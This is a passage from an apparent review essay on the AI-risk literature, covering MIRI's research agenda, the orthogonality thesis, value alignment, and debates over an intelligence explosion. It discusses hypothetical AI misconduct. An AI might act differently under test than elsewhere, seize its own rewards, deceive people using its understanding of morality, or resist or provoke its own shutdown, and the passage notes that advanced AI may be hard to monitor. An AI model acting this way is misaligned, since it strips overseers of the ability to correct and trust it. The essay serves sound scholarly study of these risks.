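The verdict on law and the economy is partly a reply to Hanson, who thinks people should worry less about what machines want and more about whether they respect property. If they do, humans could live on their savings, as pensioners do. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which a horse could have stayed employed, but eventually that wage didn't cover its feed. The example is a good argument against relying on trade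 alone to protect humans, but a weaker reply to Hanson, because horses never owned anything. Sotala and Yampolskiy also give a better answer, which is that a much cleverer trading partner could strip people of their property through legal bargains.

Their doubts about oracles have held up well. They expected competition to push owners into letting advisory systems act, as had already happened in high-frequency trading, where no human can approve each order. The popular chatbots of 2022 only answered questions, but by 2025 their makers were selling agents that browse the web and run code.

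Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict on rewards is harder to judge. They argue that a system trained by rewards stays safe only while people control the rewards, and that it may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. The success of such training in today's leading models shows that it is useful, which they hadn't denied, but doesn't show what would happen with a system strong enough to seize control of its own rewards. In 2015 there was nothing to test most of these proposals on, so they had to rely on their judgement and knowledge of the field.

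### MIRI's research agenda

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI concentrate on internal design. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they ask what researchers can do about superintelligence before anyone knows how to build it. They choose problems that researchers can make progress on now, that few others are studying, that bear on safety in particular, and that people couldn't safely leave to AI. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers. MIRI's Rob Bensinger says the version in the Springer book is the same paper "with minor changes".

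Most of the agenda is about reliable agents, which pursue whatever goal they have in the way their designers expect, even in untested situations. Soares and Fallenstein describe a search program that had to evolve an oscillating circuit. It produced one that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this design.

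They therefore want a theory of what good reasoning is, and they use chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by working through the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use Shannon's description to understand what their shortcuts are approximating.

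General intelligence has no such description yet. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, against an exact copy of itself. Using standard causal reasoning, the program treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it. The copy reasons identically, so both end up worse off than if neither had betrayed. A better theory must specify what would have happened if the program had chosen differently, although a deterministic program can make only one choice.

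A program that designs a smarter successor also needs a general reason to trust it, because it can't predict every move of something smarter than itself. Knowing that the successor reasons the same way and that this reasoning is sound would be enough, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency.

The agenda's second aim is to make machines that tolerate their designers' errors. Soares and Fallenstein want a machine that lets people correct it, and they start with a toy problem. The machine should shut down when someone presses a button, but it should have no reason to prevent or cause the press. A large reward for shutting down gives the machine a reason to press the button itself, while a small one gives it a reason to stop people from pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein call the existing solutions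 partial.

The third aim is to specify values. These are hard to write down, as Muehlhauser and Helm had argued, so the machine has to learn them from examples. But if the examples label happy people "good" and suffering people "bad", the simplest lesson may be that humans like smiling, human-shaped things, and the machine might build puppets. Soares and Fallenstein want the machine to notice that its examples don't distinguish people from puppets and ask for clarification.

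### The probability of an unproved statement

One example of the agenda's problems is how to assign a probability to the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. No one can calculate that digit, and a sensible gambler would put the chance at 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the statement's probability has to be 0 or 1.

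No real reasoner can work out every consequence of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein think that almost all of an advanced AI's reasoning would be done under this kind of uncertainty, because it couldn't work out every consequence of a plan or a piece of software. They wanted a way to assign probabilities to all mathematical statements and refine them with further thought. In one earlier attempt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of starting probabilities, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program could even approximate it.

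MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical statements. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explains it as a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it isn't, and the share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement that day. The reasoner is good if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from its prices.

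Suppose shares in statements like the one about π keep selling for 30 cents, and one in ten of the statements turns out to be true. A trader who sells a share in each gains an average of 20 cents per share, so the total profit grows without limit. The rule forbids this, so the price has to settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can pick out which digits are 7s. The algorithm gives simulated traders small budgets and pools their orders. Each day, it chooses prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

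The same rule has many other consequences. The algorithm learns patterns among mathematical statements long before it can check each statement, and it comes to assign accurate probabilities to claims about its own probabilities without creating a paradox. This solved the problem of defining good reasoning about unproved mathematics and showed that a computer can do it in principle. But the guarantees concern the long run and give little assurance about the probability assigned to a particular statement at a given time. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

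### What became of the agenda

A reader who commented on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* enjoyed the paper but doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the technology existed. The reader had found even primitive prototypes immensely valuable for thinking about safety, and concluded that the theory and the technology would have to develop together. Soares and Fallenstein answer this objection in the agenda itself, arguing that people might build a superhuman system out of shortcuts they don't understand, and that it would then be too late to start on the theory. They accept that early work may prove irrelevant but think it riskier to make no preparations. They also concede that their theories could help people build more capable AI, safe or not.

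In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review some of MIRI's papers. It concluded that progress had been limited and that other research would probably reduce the risk more, but gave MIRI $500,000. Open Philanthropy made a larger grant in 2017, partly because one reviewer thought highly of the work on logical induction.

MIRI was already hedging in 2016, when it announced in *New paper* that it would spend about half its research time on a second agenda, for systems that resemble existing machine learning. Taylor (2016) sets out eight research areas for that agenda, all concerned with specifying values or tolerating errors. Reliable agent design, the largest part of the first agenda, is not among the headings. In 2018 MIRI said it would keep most of its new research private, and in 2020 it reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely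 failed. In 2024 it made public persuasion and policy its priority because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. It also parted with its agent foundations team that year.

The forum reader was largely right about how the field would develop, since most safety researchers now run experiments on actual models. But the agenda's questions about correction and values reached people who build AI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a proposal for training AI on human feedback, lists the Springer chapter among the work it builds on. It also lists MIRI's second agenda, which MIRI published itself.

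### The other chapters

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum apply the methods of engineering risk analysis to superintelligence. One method is the fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it, alone or together. Suppose catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The risk is one in a thousand if the failures are independent, but close to one in ten if a superintelligent machine defeats all three for the same reason. Building a fault tree makes people state such assumptions, which is useful even when nobody has reliable numbers.

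Andrew Majot and Yampolskiy argue that self-improvement will run into diminishing returns, an objection that Thorstad later developed. They add that new hardware takes time to make, which would give people a chance to intervene. Whether diminishing returns limit the total improvement depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each round of improvement brings 90% of the gain of the round before, the total can never exceed ten times the first gain. If the second round brings half the first gain, the third round a third of it, and so on, the total grows without limit.

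Kent Peacock argues that singularity theorists underestimate climate change and the dependence of technology on a healthy biosphere. Ping Zheng and Mohammed-Asif Akhmad write about the organisations that steer technological change, and David Koepsell asks whether anyone could patent the singularity. Juan Durán considers whether computer simulation is already a kind of singularity in science, because it moves humans out of the centre of research. Jordi Vallverdú writes about the emotions of future minds, and Graham Clarke writes about psychoanalysis. Armstrong wrote the introduction, and Miller contributed a short set of reflections. The appendix is Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the coming singularity.

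### Blog posts, editors and review

"Singularity Blog Insights", Chapter 14 of *The Technological Singularity* (Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, 2017), reprints writing from the internet. Its credited authors are Miller, Yudkowsky, Armstrong, Scott Siskind (a psychiatrist who blogs as Scott Alexander) and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It includes Siskind's case for starting safety research early and Aaronson's sceptical "The Singularity Is Far".

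The book's other reprints include Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, MIRI's agenda and Vinge's essay, and together with this chapter they take up about half of its pages. Three of the four editors wrote or co-wrote six of the fourteen chapters, which also make up about half the pages. Editors of academic books often contribute to them, and one editor can review another's work. But the 2013 call has no rule for chapters by editors, and an outside specialist who reviews one reports to that editor's colleagues.

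For a blog post that has been public for years, review can only mean that someone judged it worth keeping. That is a reasonable service, and the chapter's title makes clear where the material came from. Stricter review doesn't guarantee much either. Sotala and Yampolskiy's journal article had two anonymous reviewers but still contains an arithmetic error. It states that halving the human share of AI research at most doubles its speed, and then that cutting the share from 50% to 1% could make it ninety-nine times as fast. Under the first rule, the maximum is fifty times. In his publication list, Sotala also warns that a peer-reviewed conference paper he wrote with Armstrong has a flawed conclusion, and thanks Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts for catching it after publication.

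The second book dropped the commentaries, which was probably a greater loss than any weakness in the reviewing. In the 2012 volume, a critic's commentary usually followed each chapter. In the 2017 volume, Yampolskiy co-wrote both a survey that takes a hard takeoff seriously and a chapter on why self-improvement may fizzle out, but no commentator asks how the two fit together. Nobody who expects an intelligence explosion replies to Peacock's doubts about energy. MIRI had shown in 2013 that blog posts could keep the older format, when it published Hanson and Yudkowsky's long online debate as a book in which they reply to each other post by post.

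## The dispute in Springer's journals

Springer's journals did not publish commentaries alongside papers on this subject, so critics had to write their own papers, and replies could take years. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) appeared in a special issue of *Minds and Machines* on the philosophy of AI, which Vincent Müller edited after a conference in Thessaloniki. It came out before the first Springer volume went on sale.

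### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to have a complicated goal, or one that wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long.

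Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A program that looks for the best plan needs some measure of "best", but the search can work the same way whatever the measure is. A superintelligence could therefore have the goal of counting grains of sand or making paperclips, and Bostrom thinks such goals would be easier to program than human ones. Convergent instrumental goals would make such a machine dangerous.

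Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and want to do it. He argues that a machine could be superb at planning without being rational in the fuller sense that would make it care about doing right. It might understand human morality perfectly and use that knowledge to deceive people.

Müller returned to the question with Michael Cannon in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), which appeared in another publisher's journal. They argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence is skill at finding means to an end, but an intelligence explosion would produce general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to question one's own goals. Defenders of the case therefore have to show that the narrower skill is enough to design better machines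 and outwit people. It may well be enough, since Good's argument doesn't require a machine that reflects on its aims.

### What AI should be aligned with

If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, somebody has to choose them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, takes up that choice in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), also in *Minds and Machines*. Gabriel distinguishes several things that people might mean by "aligned" AI. Suppose someone who is trying to give up smoking tells a household AI to order cigarettes:

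- An AI aligned with **instructions** does exactly what the words say.
- One aligned with **intentions** works out what the person meant, such as one packet of the usual brand.
- One aligned with **preferences** might look at past purchases and order more, or ask what the person would want if well informed and thinking clearly, and order none.
- One aligned with **interests** puts the person's health first, whatever they prefer.
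- One aligned with **values** does what it morally ought to do, so it also considers the children who would breathe the smoke.

People can prefer things that hurt themselves or others, and an AI that serves one person's interests may still neglect everybody else's. Gabriel therefore favours aligning AI with values, but people disagree about those. Even if someone found the true moral theory, people who rejected it could reasonably object to living under machines that enforced it. Gabriel wants principles that people with different moral views can all accept as fair.

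One way to find these principles is to look for existing agreement, for example on human rights. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their place in society. People could also vote, though the result would depend on who votes and how the votes are counted. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance with about 2,500 people. Participants who didn't know their position in a harvesting game were more likely to want an AI assistant to help the worst-off player.

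None of this requires an intelligence explosion. Gabriel also partly answers Hanson's worry about "value totalitarianism". Fair principles would not simply be the winner's own, but the winner would still have to adopt them.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which appeared online in *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024. In his more detailed version of the 2012 editors' definition, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Unlike some of the 2012 sceptics, he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level.

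Even exponential growth may be too slow for this. A thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion. Yet hyperbolic growth can last a long time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

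Thorstad wants extraordinary evidence for so extraordinary a claim, and offers four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- **Bottlenecks.** Steps that nobody can speed up limit the whole process, like the last human tasks in Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument.
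- **Physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions.
- **Intelligence lags behind computing power.** In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains in performance.

Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Gaining 400 Elo points multiplies a chess player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure that does grow exponentially, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since provided one. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Like a chess rating, it isn't the same as intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports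 that time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

Thorstad is more persuasive about his opponents' evidence. Chalmers's argument requires increases in intelligence to bring at least proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Turing, whose design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount but led to the computer. Thorstad replies that a case from the very beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still available, is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. The example also fails to connect intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems.

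In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives a model that readers can calculate with. The growth rate of intelligence equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose that difficulty is 1/*I*, so that it falls as intelligence *I* rises, and that effort is a constant human contribution *c* plus the machine's own contribution *I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(*c* + *I*).

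If humans alone would double *I* every 18 months, and the machine initially contributes as much as they do, *I* doubles in 7.5 months. It reaches a thousand times its starting value shortly before the end of month 18, when it becomes infinite.

Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the assumption that improvement gets easier. He bases this assumption on Moore's law, supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But research effort on chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If difficulty stays constant, the model gives exponential growth, and if difficulty rises, growth is slower than exponential.

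Thorstad is right about this, but his example is less discouraging than it looks. At a rate of one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count. Ideas did become harder to find, but chips improved much faster than the difficulty grew.

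The November 2022 working paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits the argument better. Yet the published paper also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, even though weak arguments for a claim do not show that it is false.

### Can automated research outrun diminishing returns?

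Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, turns the comparison between effort and results into a test. They imagine AI doing all the research on AI software with a fixed supply of chips. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, is exponential if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

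In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months (fizzle) | Papers needed (explosion) | Months (explosion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

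Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last but has only twice as many researchers to write them, so it takes one and a half times as long. In the explosion, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, so it takes three-quarters as long as the last. The waiting times then add up to eight months, at which point the model's output becomes infinite. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so *r* is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

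Software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles out. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in ten months. A slowdown that starts after that much improvement may come too late to make Thorstad's argument reassuring.

Eth and Davidson estimate from past progress in image recognition and other fields that *r* is between 1 and 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because earlier researchers had a growing number of chips for their experiments. They think an explosion is at least fairly likely, but their range extends well below the threshold for one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also finds the evidence mixed and hyperbolic growth plausible.

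Chips are the most serious obstacle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion is possible if extra research labour can replace computing power. If the two are complements, like cooks and ovens, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. An explosion would then happen only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce it. Estimates of how well labour can replace computing power range from hardly at all to easily.

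Time is another constraint. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time an AI takes to produce its successor shrinks towards zero. If every new model needs a two-month training run, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity in Bostrom's month 18. Eth and Davidson expect training runs to get shorter. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model.

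Davidson also replied directly to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*, written with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that they consider nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that a quick, dangerous rise in capability is credible.

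Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer. The copies would start with identical ideas but could retrain, while a company that hired more people would have to accept less and less able ones. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The example with papers counts each copy as a full researcher, so if the reader is right, it overstates how quickly the workforce grows. Another comment pointed out a misplaced decimal point in the draft.

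### The evidence of 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR studied AI research inside Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to around 1.8 times the earlier rate. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

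Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but says that no system can yet design its successor without help. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admits it does not know how to reach that point safely.

Progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. A new training method can speed up progress once without making the next method easier to find.

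Tadepalli asks whether the speed-up could sustain itself and replaces *r* with two ratios, one for efficiency (the amount of research an AI does with a given amount of computing) and one for capability (the share of research tasks AI can do). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit progress, as Thorstad's point about bottlenecks implies, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both ratios to exceed 1.

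Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency ratio is the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 in logarithmic units, divided by the growth in research staff, 0.86. Individual estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17, which would give ratios from about 0.1 to 1.4. When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Measuring the true rate of efficiency growth would help most, removing 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

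### Safety without an explosion

Thorstad's paper is part of a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which Kirk-Giannini edited with Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that funded a fellowship for philosophers in 2023. Kirk-Giannini and several of the issue's contributors were fellows. Despite these ties, the issue also includes strong criticism of the case for catastrophe.

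In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but none towards several other goals on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe. Elliott Thornley gives more cause for concern in *The Shutdown Problem*, proving that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press of their shutdown button, the difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein had described. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe that builds up through many smaller harms.

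Thorstad approves of attempts to argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but thinks anyone making such an argument has more to prove. If AI improves slowly, people have time to respond and rival systems have time to appear. If the machines are less than godlike, someone has to explain how they could end civilisation. And if the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually cause it. The third point is much weaker now that AI has advanced, but the first two are still worth answering.

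Springer's *AI and Ethics*, founded in 2021, covers the ethics, regulation and policy of AI, including systems already in use, but it also publishes work on catastrophe. In *Symbiosis, Not Alignment* (2023), Simon Friederich argues that AI that faithfully carries out its operators' intentions could be catastrophic because it would give those operators so much power. If he is right, Gabriel's distinction between intentions and values matters even if Thorstad is right about growth. Yampolskiy, an editor of the 2017 volume, argues in *On Monitorability of AI* (2024) that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI for new capabilities before they emerge.

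References roughly show how these discussions connect. Thorstad cites both Springer volumes and draws on the chapters by Modis and by Loosemore and Goertzel, but the two arguments he examines at length come from the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and an Oxford University Press book. Tadepalli's references, about 40 in all, are mostly economics papers and technical reports. They include neither Springer volume and nothing by Chalmers, Bostrom or Thorstad. Citations are a poor measure of agreement, since Thorstad cites Bostrom mainly to disagree with him. Citation totals also favour older work, and they vary between databases because Google Scholar counts many theses and preprints that Scopus leaves out.
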